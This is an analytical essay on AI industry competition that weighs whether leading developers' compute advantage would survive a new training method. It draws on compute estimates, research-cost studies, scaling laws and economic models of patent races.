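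Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines had rivaled the leading developers by the start of 2026. Safe Superintelligence had released no model, and Thinking Machines' main product was a service for fine-tuning other developers' open-weight models. Both also lost founders to richer companies. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left Thinking Machines in January 2026 to return to OpenAI.

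LeCun's Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which focuses on world models, raised about $1 billion in early 2026. The most senior founders to follow him are former Gemini leaders Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, whose Discovery Loop Google backs.

These companies are too young for their lack of results to count heavily against them, particularly those looking for a method that does not exist yet. But to succeed, a company with $2 billion that discovered a new method would also have to keep its staff, and then build a large model before rivals with many times its compute copied the idea. The 29 young laboratories in The Economist's count raised $23 billion in total, and Meta spent more than half that on its share of Scale alone.

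Sequoia grouped DeepSeek with Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines as companies that claimed talent as their main advantage. Of the three, only DeepSeek had released a strong model of its own, and it had access to a hedge fund's chips. Its success is better evidence that a talented team can stay close behind the leading developers with moderate compute than that a new company can take the lead with very little.

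### What could slow copying down

The easiest way for a leader to protect its methods is to publish less, as OpenAI has done since GPT-3. Followers can also withhold their work. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, which leaves larger rivals less to learn from.

Restricting access to the strongest models would slow distillation. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected customers. It also now shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full reasoning. Anthropic says that when Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, the safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. One developer's precautions may therefore only send a follower to a rival with weaker ones.

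Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that measures short of a ban will do much to stop distillation. Chinese students, programmers and professors also want access to American models, and can buy it on a grey market for 70% to 90% below the official price. Some sellers record the conversations and sell them to AI developers, so distillation is partly a by-product of ordinary demand. Uren thinks the American export controls on Fable and Mythos, which the government lifted at the end of June 2026, would probably have stopped distillation, but only because they shut out nearly everybody.

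Tighter security would protect against theft, the fastest way for a method to spread. A thief who obtained a model's weights would have the finished model at once, and stolen source code could reveal the method. According to a Google report cited by CNN, hackers are increasingly targeting both.

The hardest thing to hide about a new method is that it works, because selling a product that uses it reveals this. A developer could use the method only internally, as DeepMind did when it kept Gopher unpublished for a year. Rivals would then have less reason to try similar methods, but the developer would earn nothing from customers in the meantime.

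## Whether an advantage in compute survives a change of method

A small developer that discovers the next method has to profit from it before larger rivals copy it. The main argument for entrenchment is that the small developer won't have time, because the rivals can run the new method in the data centres they built for the old one.

### The argument for entrenchment

*Capital and Industry*, a 2025 essay by the author of *The Warring States Period*, lists three ways a new company could still win. Better architectures could cancel out the incumbents' advantage in capital. A company such as Safe Superintelligence could find a method that makes the transformer obsolete. Or the big advance could come in a separate field, such as robotics. A reader replied in a comment that the incumbents would win in the first two cases anyway. The reply has four premises:

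1. A method that beats the current one with little compute will do better still with more.
2. Incumbents have no strong commitment to the older method, so they can turn their chips to the new one.
3. They can copy it within months.
4. A rival needs one to two years to match their compute, even with as much money as a government could provide.

If all four hold, the incumbents will be running the new method at a larger scale before its discoverer can catch up in compute.

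The first premise resembles a claim by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that can absorb more of it overtake those that rely on human expertise. But Sutton was comparing methods, and his reasoning has little bearing on competition between companies. If computation becomes four times cheaper for everyone, a developer with a tenth of its rival's budget can still buy only a tenth as much.

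The commenter's example is reasoning training, which all the leading developers adopted soon after o1. It is an imperfect test of whether incumbents can adopt an outsider's method, because OpenAI was already an incumbent when it developed this one. No small outsider has discovered a major new method at today's scale.

The fourth premise was false when OpenAI overtook Google. Rethink Priorities estimated that GPT-3's compute cost $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts, and one investor could supply that much. Costs are now far higher. Nesov's *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* (2025) puts the price of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024 and $35–45 billion in 2026.

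### What an entrant could do in five months

Suppose again that an incumbent has ten units of compute and an entrant has one, but that the entrant finds a method 20 times as efficient. The entrant then has 20 units of effective compute to the incumbent's ten. Five months later, roughly the time that rivals took to respond to o1, the incumbent has a working version of the method and 200 units of effective compute, which restores its tenfold lead.

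To stay level, the entrant would have to multiply its compute by ten in those five months, doubling it every month and a half. OpenAI, with far more money, multiplied its compute by about 4.5 in the whole of 2025. At that pace a tenfold increase takes a year and a half, and the incumbent's compute would be growing too. The entrant could instead discover a second method, but that method would have to be more than ten times as efficient as the first to restore the entrant's lead.

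More realistically, the entrant could train one or two models, win some customers and raise money. Suppose the incumbent's ten units of compute are a one-gigawatt data centre campus, which the commenter prices at about $45 billion. The entrant has one unit, so it would need roughly $40 billion to build the other nine, and the new data centres would open long after the incumbent had copied the method.

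The entrant does even worse if the method's gain grows with scale, as the transformer's does. Suppose the method multiplies effective compute by 20 for a developer with one unit, and that this gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The entrant's one unit then becomes 20 effective units, and the incumbent's ten units become 400. The entrant is now 20 times behind, up from ten times before its discovery.

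The opposite can also happen. If a developer with *C* units of compute gets 20*C*ˢ from each unit, its effective compute is

*E* = 20*C*¹⁺ˢ,

and a tenfold advantage in compute becomes an advantage of 10¹⁺ˢ in effective compute. When the gain halves with every tenfold increase, *s* is about −0.3 and the incumbent is only five times ahead. Its advantage disappears entirely when *s* reaches −1, because extra compute then adds nothing.

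### How much compute the main developers have

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could in theory do the same amount of calculation. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's from 209,000 to over 1 million. The table's other rows draw on Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the two essays for investors and Epoch AI's spending figures, and are not directly comparable.

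| Developer | Compute | Where its chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, mostly Nvidia chips |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, plus 220,000 chips from SpaceX in 2026 | Rents Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips |
| Google | The whole company has almost as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined | Designs and owns its chips, and rents 110,000 more from SpaceX |
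| SpaceX | Enough to rent out 330,000 chips in 2026 | Owns two very large data centres, Colossus 1 and 2 |
| Meta | Planned capital spending of $72 billion in 2025, for all its businesses | Owns data centres |
| MiniMax and Zhipu | Together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025 | American export controls limit what they can buy |

The estimates for the two leaders are rough. Epoch AI based OpenAI's figure mainly on the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that the company disclosed, and gives a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its figure for Anthropic starts from 1.4 gigawatts, which comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less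 by using Amazon's and Google's chips.

By these estimates, OpenAI had less than twice as much compute as Anthropic. With a ratio that small, a modest improvement in method could change which of them leads, so the carry-over argument is not enough to determine which will lead. The argument does apply to the much larger gap between these companies and developers such as MiniMax.

Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If the method changed, the two leaders would therefore bring contracts and the revenue to pay for them. Anthropic multiplied its compute roughly fivefold in one year without owning data centres, and an entrant could do the same if it found partners willing to supply it.

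### Whether more compute keeps paying

The first premise fails if extra compute stops making much difference. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that this will happen to language models. They expect "meek" models, those whose developers have limited budgets, to approach the performance of the best ones.

They start from a scaling law like DeepMind's:

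*L* = *L*₀ + *A* / *C*ᵅ,

where *C* is compute, *L*₀ is the unavoidable part of the loss and *α* is 0.155. Ten times the compute removes 30% of the avoidable loss. If the avoidable loss is 0.8, that is an improvement of 0.24, but if it is 0.1, the improvement is only 0.03.

Gundlach and colleagues then imagine two developers that each begin with $1,000 to spend on training. Better chips and algorithms multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 a year for both. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, while the other developer's budget stays the same. Under their formula, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years the gap is only about 0.09, although the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much.

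The model assumes that the meek developer gets every algorithmic improvement as soon as the leader does. If it had to wait for each one, it would fall further behind than the formula implies.

It also describes only one method, trained on ordinary text. A paradigm shift would put developers at the start of a new curve, where compute helps most. The flattening that Gundlach and colleagues predict would therefore help followers more between shifts than just after one. They say they are uncertain about reinforcement learning and about models that generate their own training data, since such models can learn skills well beyond imitating text.

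Loss can also be a poor guide to usefulness, as OpenAI's nearly flat loss between 2022 and early 2026 showed. Small differences matter in long tasks, where one mistake can spoil the result. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time, but at 90% per step it will complete the task only about 12% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that the leader keeps its advantage for longer on tasks with more steps. They also accept that in competitive games, a player with rapidly growing compute might keep extending its lead.

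Their evidence is mixed. They compared the best model that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price, and the gap between their scores on a hard exam-style test had shrunk greatly by 2025. But leading developers can sell cheap models too, so this is better evidence that customers can buy good models cheaply than that small developers are catching up. When they used small models as a proxy for small training budgets, the gap looked constant or growing, though they call the result inconclusive. On Epoch AI's index, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral were all further behind the leader in August 2026 than just before o1 was released.

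A new method might also reach very high ability with very little compute. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics doesn't rule this out. Economist Writing Every Day's *Learning the Bitter Lesson at EconLog* (2026) relays a reader's point that more efficient models might not need more hardware. It also quotes Ilya Sutskever as saying that AI is moving from an "age of scaling" to an "age of research".

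The commenter replies that an incumbent would apply the efficient method to all of its chips. Suppose the entrant needs only one unit of compute to build and run a system that can do a skilled engineer's job. Once the incumbent has copied the system, it can run ten times as many of these systems as the entrant. Low compute needs would help the entrant only if more compute added nothing, or if the entrant gained something in the first five months that rivals could not take back.

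Some new methods may even preserve an advantage gained under the old one. *Slowdown After 2028*, another LessWrong post, points to signs that current reasoning training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If so, a developer that spent more on pretraining would still be ahead after everyone had learned to train reasoning models.

### Chips that do not suit the new method

An advantage in compute may not survive if the new method needs different hardware. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for when an idea succeeds because it suits the hardware of its time, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. The transformer is an example, because it suited the parallel chips that developers already used.

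The hardware lottery probably favours incumbents. Researchers test new ideas on the chips they have, and an idea that runs badly on those chips usually looks like a bad idea. A method that does well in these tests is therefore likely to suit the incumbents' chips too.

If somebody found a method that needed new hardware, the incumbents' present chips could lose most of their value. An incumbent with ten units of compute that ran the method at a twentieth of the normal speed would in effect have half a unit. But the entrant would need a supply of new chips too, and the incumbents could place larger orders. Chip factories switch to new designs fairly easily, according to Second Thoughts, though large deliveries take years. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra system, announced for 2027, not to reach most of its planned numbers until 2029.

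A method with different hardware needs could more easily change the incumbents' ranking. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power. If a new method had run badly on them, Anthropic would have lost about half of its compute, while OpenAI, which mostly uses Nvidia chips, would have lost very little. Nesov argues that hardware already limits what developers can offer. He expects Google's Ironwood chips to let Google and Anthropic serve larger models to all their users in 2026 and 2027, and thinks OpenAI may have to wait for Rubin Ultra to do the same.

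H100-equivalents count only how many simple operations a chip can do per second, so they would not reveal differences in memory or in the speed of connections between chips. If the next method relied more on either, the ranking of developers by usable compute could change even if none of them bought new hardware.

### Chips that are busy serving customers

An incumbent cannot use all of its compute for a new method, because customers are using some of it. Second Thoughts describes a severe compute shortage in the spring of 2026, after people began leaving AI agents to work for hours at a time. AI companies tightened their usage limits, Anthropic's services failed often, and rental prices rose even for four-year-old H100 chips.

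If the incumbent in the example needs six of its ten units to serve customers, it has four left, and its advantage over the entrant falls from ten times to four. The entrant would draw level only if serving customers took nine of the ten units. Leading developers are far from that point. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training in 2025. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that developers could increase their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, partly by devoting a larger share of their total compute to training.

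Some of the compute is harder to redirect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude for their own customers, which Epoch AI estimates took roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. The entrant would also have to commit compute to customers once its method attracted them, and with only one unit it would run out of chips much sooner.

### Renting instead of building

An entrant can rent data centres instead of building them. In 2026 SpaceX had spare chips because its earlier Grok models were no longer competitive. *The Warring States Period* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for 220,000 chips and Alphabet $920 million a month for 110,000.

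These deals show that a developer can get very large amounts of compute without waiting for new buildings, but at a high price. A commenter on the essay calculates that Alphabet is paying about $48 billion a year per gigawatt, four times the usual rate under a five-year contract. The entrant that needed another 900 megawatts would pay about $43 billion a year at Alphabet's rate. At the usual rate it would pay about $11 billion a year, but would have to commit to about $54 billion over five years. The 29 young research companies in The Economist's count raised less than half of that $54 billion in total.

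Investors might still pay if the entrant's results were good enough. *The Warring States Period* acknowledges underestimating how aggressively investors would finance challengers. But both of SpaceX's big customers were already leading developers, which suggests that, in a shortage, spare chips tend to go to companies with large revenues.

Larger data centres are likely to take longer to build, since Epoch AI finds that delays add up as scale increases. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* cites an earlier estimate that power plants of more than three gigawatts take about five years to build, though Epoch AI expects that strong government support could change this a great deal.

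Incumbents can also reuse what they have built. The commenter on *Capital and Industry* estimates that a developer with five gigawatts of data centres will have spent about $200 billion, including $140 billion on computing hardware. When the chips are out of date, the incumbent can replace them and keep much of the remaining $60 billion worth of buildings and power equipment, while an entrant has to pay for everything. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot keep growing at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. If growth slows, entrants could find it easier to catch up because incumbents would be expanding less quickly.

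### A method that stays secret

The third premise depends on the incumbents knowing there is something to copy, as they did once OpenAI announced o1. An entrant that told nobody about its method could delay the start of the five months, and in the example it would have twice the incumbent's effective compute until then.

Secrecy gives the entrant less time than it seems to. If the incumbent's compute grows 4.5 times a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, its ten units will become 20 in about five and a half months, and it will have caught up using the old method unless the entrant has also been adding compute. Adding compute takes money, which companies usually raise by showing results. Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars without releasing a model, so a famous founder can avoid this problem for a while, but the company's funds are small compared with the cost of a one-gigawatt campus.

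Some incumbents are slow to copy even well-known methods. Second Thoughts wrote in the spring of 2026 that only five companies had been able to spend billions on a leading model, and that Meta, xAI and Google were having little success for their money. That was too harsh on Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led Artificial Analysis' index in the autumn of 2026. But xAI could not make good use of its Colossus 1 data centre and handed it to Anthropic, which shows that compute does not guarantee a good model.

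Their failures do not help the entrant much, because a single fast incumbent can overtake it. If each of the five independently had an even chance of copying the method within five months, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. The one that succeeded might not be the previous leader. According to Second Thoughts, the current leaders are at least as likely to absorb a startup's new idea as the startup is to pass them, which is a more cautious forecast than the commenter's.

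### When compute does not carry over

Several partial failures could together cancel the incumbent's advantage. In the example, the incumbent begins with ten times the entrant's compute. If it can free only 40% of its chips for the new method, its advantage falls to four times. If those chips run the method half as well as the entrant's do, it falls to two times. If the entrant then rents enough chips to double its compute, the two are level. Each of these assumptions is plausible, but all three are unlikely to hold at once.

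A single failure would be enough if it were extreme. Compute would not carry over if:

- the new method hardly improved with more compute, at least up to the level of ability that mattered most;
- it needed hardware that the incumbents lacked and could not quickly buy;
- every incumbent took longer to copy it than the discoverer took to build or rent comparable compute, probably a year or more;
- the discoverer got access to an incumbent's data centres.

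The last is the most plausible, because OpenAI did much the same with Microsoft. Today the obvious partners would be companies with plenty of chips and weaker models, such as Meta and SpaceX. SpaceX has already bought Cursor, which makes programming software, and used its data to train Grok 4.5, which is much more competitive than earlier versions. If such a company bought or backed the entrant in the example, it could immediately apply the new method to its own ten units of compute and have 200 units of effective compute while OpenAI and Anthropic were still copying the method.

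## Whether more compute helps a developer find the next method

A small developer with a better method could partner with a company that owns data centres, but it has to find the method first. If finding one takes nearly as much compute as scaling it up, the incumbents will probably make most of the discoveries. If it takes only a few chips, good ideas matter more.

Finding a method usually means having an idea, training small models to see whether it helps, comparing many versions, and checking that the gain survives in larger models. The idea takes no compute, but each later step tends to take more than the one before. Published research mostly documents the early steps, while company accounts cover the whole search, so the two can give very different impressions of how much compute discovery takes.

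### What published methods cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. They include the transformer, ways of splitting text into tokens, faster but less precise arithmetic, and ways of spreading a training run across many chips.

For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute needed to train every model in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded the speed of the researchers' hardware. The transformer paper's experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than twice the compute needed to train the large version alone.

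Some innovations need fast hardware but very little calculation. ZeRO, for example, splits the data that training keeps in memory across many chips. It doesn't change the results, so its inventors didn't have to train a whole model to check it, but they needed hardware equal to about 50 Nvidia H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount of calculation.

Among the other 27, the compute needed grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed across the list grew about 2.1-fold a year. Because a dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before, spending on a typical innovation must have roughly doubled annually.

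Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a legal limit on compute would have ruled out. A cap at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100 chips. Renting eight H100s for a year at $2 an hour per chip costs about $140,000, which almost any startup can afford.

However, the half that would have been possible consists mostly of older methods. All eight innovations from 2024 took more computation than the 18 least compute-intensive ones, and seven took at least 1,500 times as much as the transformer. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 innovations, none from 2024, so the result for eight H100s is weak evidence about recent research.

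Developing recent methods still took much less compute than training a leading model. Barnett projects that by 2028, innovations that need significant compute will take a median of 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, on hardware with a median equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Both figures are 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A company with $2 billion, such as Safe Superintelligence, could easily rent that many chips.

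### What the estimates leave out

Barnett counted only the experiments researchers reported. If a team tests 20 ideas with equal compute and publishes the one that works, his method counts a twentieth of the compute. He calls his figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since they could have used less.

He also left out the earlier research each innovation built on and later work that tested the innovations at larger scale. The list contains no secret methods from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It covers only pretraining, so it omits reasoning training, the most recent paradigm shift. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3.

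The study is therefore good evidence that demonstrating a good idea can take little compute. But a developer looking for the next method doesn't know which idea is good, and may have to spend compute testing many bad ones.

### What developers spend on experiments

Company accounts suggest that this search is expensive. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers' total spending on research compute with the cost of the final training runs for the models they released.

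| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and training models that the companies never released. Zhipu and MiniMax disclosed their totals when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's total is less certain because Epoch AI based it on press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the final months of 2024.

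Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final run as

cost = FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that training achieves. For example, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation on Nvidia H800 chips takes about 3.4 million chip-hours, or $6.7 million at $2 an hour. Utilisation is usually lower in experiments, because chips sit idle between tests and jobs fail. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the calculation than of the spending.

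A follower should be able to skip many experiments by learning from the leaders, and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Zhipu doesn't. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if we leave out its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain.

More recent accounts don't separate experiments from final training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

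These totals are far larger than the cost of any method on Barnett's list. Multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving design, took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP. That costs about $350,000 at 25% utilisation and $1.75 million at 5%, by Denain and Wu's formula. Even at the higher figure, OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute other than final runs would have paid for about 2,500 projects of that size.

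Demonstrating good ideas once therefore accounted for less than half of OpenAI's experiment spending. Some of the rest probably paid for failures and for larger tests of promising ideas, which help a developer find new methods. Some went to improving the next product. Nobody outside the company knows the proportions, so ten times the experiment compute does not imply ten times the discoveries.

### Gains that appear only at scale

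More compute would help a developer find new methods most if good methods looked bad in small tests. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

The experiments started with a small transformer and removed or replaced one component at a time. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Combined with the switch from an LSTM, the usual recurrent network before the transformer, they improved it only 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap.

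Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage was about eightfold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. They extrapolated that the gain from adopting the transformer was about 350-fold at the amount of compute typically used for a notable model in 2023. By then, DeepMind's correction to OpenAI's scaling laws had added another 3.7-fold, and all the other advances in the study had added only 2.6-fold.

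To see how a gain can grow with scale, suppose the avoidable loss is proportional to *C*^−0.08 with an old method and *C*^−0.10 with a new one, where *C* is compute. Since

*C*^−0.10 = (*C*^1.25)^−0.08,

using the new method is like having *C*^1.25 units of compute for the old one. A developer with ten times its rival's compute would then have about 18 times the effective compute. A developer with very little compute might see no gain at all.

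The 350-fold figure is uncertain because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and extrapolating so far beyond that turns a small error in a curve's slope into a large error in the estimate. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small experiments can mislead. The researchers added methods to small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and measured the gain, which is the number of training steps the original model needed to reach a given loss divided by the number the altered model needed. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

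| Method | What it does | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embedding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Multi-query attention | Stores less data about earlier tokens | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Lets each token draw on only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

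A developer that could train only the smaller model would have concluded that sparse attention nearly doubled the compute needed for training. At the larger size, it needed only slightly more compute than training without it. But neither attention method saved compute at either size, and Sanderson and colleagues could test only two sizes with short training runs. They found that a method's disadvantage shrank with scale, which is weaker evidence that more compute helps a developer find better methods than a saving at the larger size would have been.

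A small developer can reduce this problem by training models of several sizes and comparing the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues used this method on tiny models to detect the transformer's growing advantage. The method is risky, as the error in OpenAI's first scaling laws showed. An incumbent can avoid that risk by training the larger model.

The evidence is still unsettled. For mixture-of-experts models, for example, Sanderson and colleagues think the gain depends on scale and estimate it at 7 to 11 times, mostly for models that take over 10²³ FLOP to train. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. Neither team tested the design, and the 11-fold figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, which differ in many other ways.

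Neither study covers reasoning training, but discovering it probably also depended on earlier spending, because a developer with a weak base model could have tried the right method and seen it fail.

### Who has found the major methods

The main evidence that compute helps developers discover new methods is that Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of it, introduced the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI acknowledges that these discoveries may not have needed much compute, but finds it telling that compute-rich developers made them.

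That reply is weaker than it looks, because the same companies also employed more researchers and paid them more. Suppose every researcher had the same chance of finding a new method each year, whatever compute they had. A company with 1,000 researchers would make ten times as many discoveries on average as one with 100, and it would usually have more chips too. Companies with more chips would therefore tend to make more discoveries, even though the chips hadn't caused them. Automated researchers could make the two effects even harder to separate, because companies could use compute to add research staff.

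Universities have many researchers and little compute, and they produced only seven of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list. Companies produced the other 29. This suggests that researchers alone are not enough. But the list contains only methods that Meta and DeepSeek chose to use, and companies may be better at producing practical improvements for reasons besides compute, such as pay and focus.

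Some of the university methods were also widely useful. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 share five innovations, two of which came from universities: byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens, and AdamW, which adjusts parameters during training. All five took less than 10²⁰ FLOP to develop. The five are older than most of the list, so they have had more time to spread.

Differences in compute also do little to explain which rich company makes a discovery. Google had more chips than OpenAI when OpenAI built GPT-3, but had divided them among many researchers. If only a large test can show that the next method works, a developer's willingness to run that test may matter as much as its total compute.

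### Whether scarcity leads to better methods

Having fewer chips could even help a developer find more efficient methods. Epoch AI suggests developers short of chips have a reason to try risky ideas that would save a lot of compute. Leading developers may prefer proven methods because a failed training run costs them far more. Barnett also thinks limits on compute could push researchers towards methods that need less of it.

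DeepSeek, the usual example, developed multi-head latent attention and GRPO, its algorithm for reasoning training. Sanderson and colleagues report that its chief executive has said the company's problem was American bans on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

However, multi-head latent attention took more compute to develop than all but two of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, and one of those two was also DeepSeek's. The company's five innovations together used less than a fifth as much compute as pretraining DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek had few chips compared with OpenAI, but many more than a university laboratory or a typical startup, so its record is evidence about moderately well-equipped followers.

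Rich companies also have reasons to save compute, since they pay to serve many users. In 2019, five years before DeepSeek introduced its design, Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention at Google, which had plenty of chips. His method addresses the same memory problem and made one part of a translation model about 12 times faster at writing text. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek work harder on efficiency, but there is little sign that it gave DeepSeek ideas that richer developers would have missed.

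## How random breakthroughs should enter models of an AI race

More compute probably raises a developer's chance of finding the next method, but no amount of it guarantees a discovery in a particular year. A forecast of who will lead after the next paradigm shift therefore has to allow for luck. Economists have modelled research races for decades and have treated luck in very different ways, so that a head start gives no advantage in some models and decides the race from the outset in others.

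### Races in which past effort gives no lead

Models of patent races usually assume that discoveries follow a Poisson process, in which events happen at a constant average rate *λ*. The chance of an event in a very short time d*t* is *λ* d*t*, however long ago the last one happened, and the chance of none during a period *t* is e^−*λt*. If a field makes one breakthrough every two years on average, *λ* is 0.5 a year and the chance of a year without one is e^−0.5, or 61%. After ten years without a breakthrough, the chance that the next year will pass without one is still 61%.

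Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, used this process for a race in which each firm's spending sets its own rate of discovery and the first to succeed takes the prize. We can work out how likely each firm is to win. Call firm *i*'s rate *λᵢ* and the sum of all the firms' rates *Λ*. Firm *i* wins at time *t* if nobody has succeeded before then, which has probability e^−*Λt*, and if it succeeds in the next instant, which has probability *λᵢ* d*t*. Adding this up over all times gives

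*P*(firm *i* is first) = ∫ *λᵢ* e^−*Λt* d*t* = *λᵢ* / *Λ*.

A developer with a breakthrough rate of 0.15 a year in a field with a total rate of 0.5 has a 30% chance of making the next breakthrough, whenever it comes.

In Loury's version, firms pay for their research at the start, and each spends less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, let firms pay year by year until somebody succeeds, and then each spends more when it has more rivals. Both models assume that a firm's past research has no effect on its present chance of success. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that such a contest is not really a race, because nobody can pull ahead. Reinganum's model, in which she found that incumbents have less reason to hurry, makes the same assumption.

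For AI, this assumption would mean that a company with five years' experience of reinforcement learning was no closer to a reasoning model than a company that started yesterday with the same budget. That is hard to believe, since OpenAI had worked for years on the techniques behind o1. The assumption is more reasonable for a method so new that nobody has relevant experience.

### Head starts and stages

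At the other extreme, in a 1983 model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's chance of discovery rises with the time it has spent on the research. Two firms pay the same yearly cost, but one starts slightly earlier. Research would be profitable for one firm alone, but not for two that both refused to give up. The firm that started later therefore drops out immediately, even if it was only a day behind.

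If both firms continued, the early firm would be the first to gain enough experience to make carrying on worthwhile even against a rival that never gave up. It would then be certain to stay, so the later firm would expect a loss and leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the later one doesn't spend the money. Because discovery is random, the later firm might well have won, and its chances might have been almost as good as the leader's, but it leaves because it can never become more likely to win than the early firm.

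A tiny head start is no longer decisive if the research has stages. Suppose the prize is worth 100. In the first stage, each firm pays 12 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.3 a year. In the second, each pays 10 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a year. With a 10% discount rate, a firm alone in the second stage is worth (0.5 × 100 − 10) / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 67. With a rival also in that stage, the firm is worth only (0.5 × 100 − 10) / (0.1 + 2 × 0.5), or about 36.

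Both firms have reason to compete in the first stage, because a year of research costs 12 and brings a 0.3 chance of gaining 67, which is worth about 20. Once one firm finishes that stage, the other can gain only 36, so a year of its research is worth about 11. That is less than the research costs, so it gives up. A firm that entered late can therefore overtake the leader and drive it out with a single lucky success.

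Fudenberg and colleagues also found that a follower can get ahead if firms learn about each other's research only after a delay, because the leader cannot respond in time. As the delay approaches zero, a small head start becomes decisive again. AI developers keep some of their research secret, as DeepMind did with its Gopher model for a year.

The theory that followers drop out of a race fits some AI companies. Character.AI, Inflection and Adept all lost their key people to much richer companies in 2024. But Meta and Mistral kept competing after they fell far behind. A patent race has one prize, while an AI developer in fifth place can still sell its models, so followers in AI have less reason to leave than patent-race models imply.

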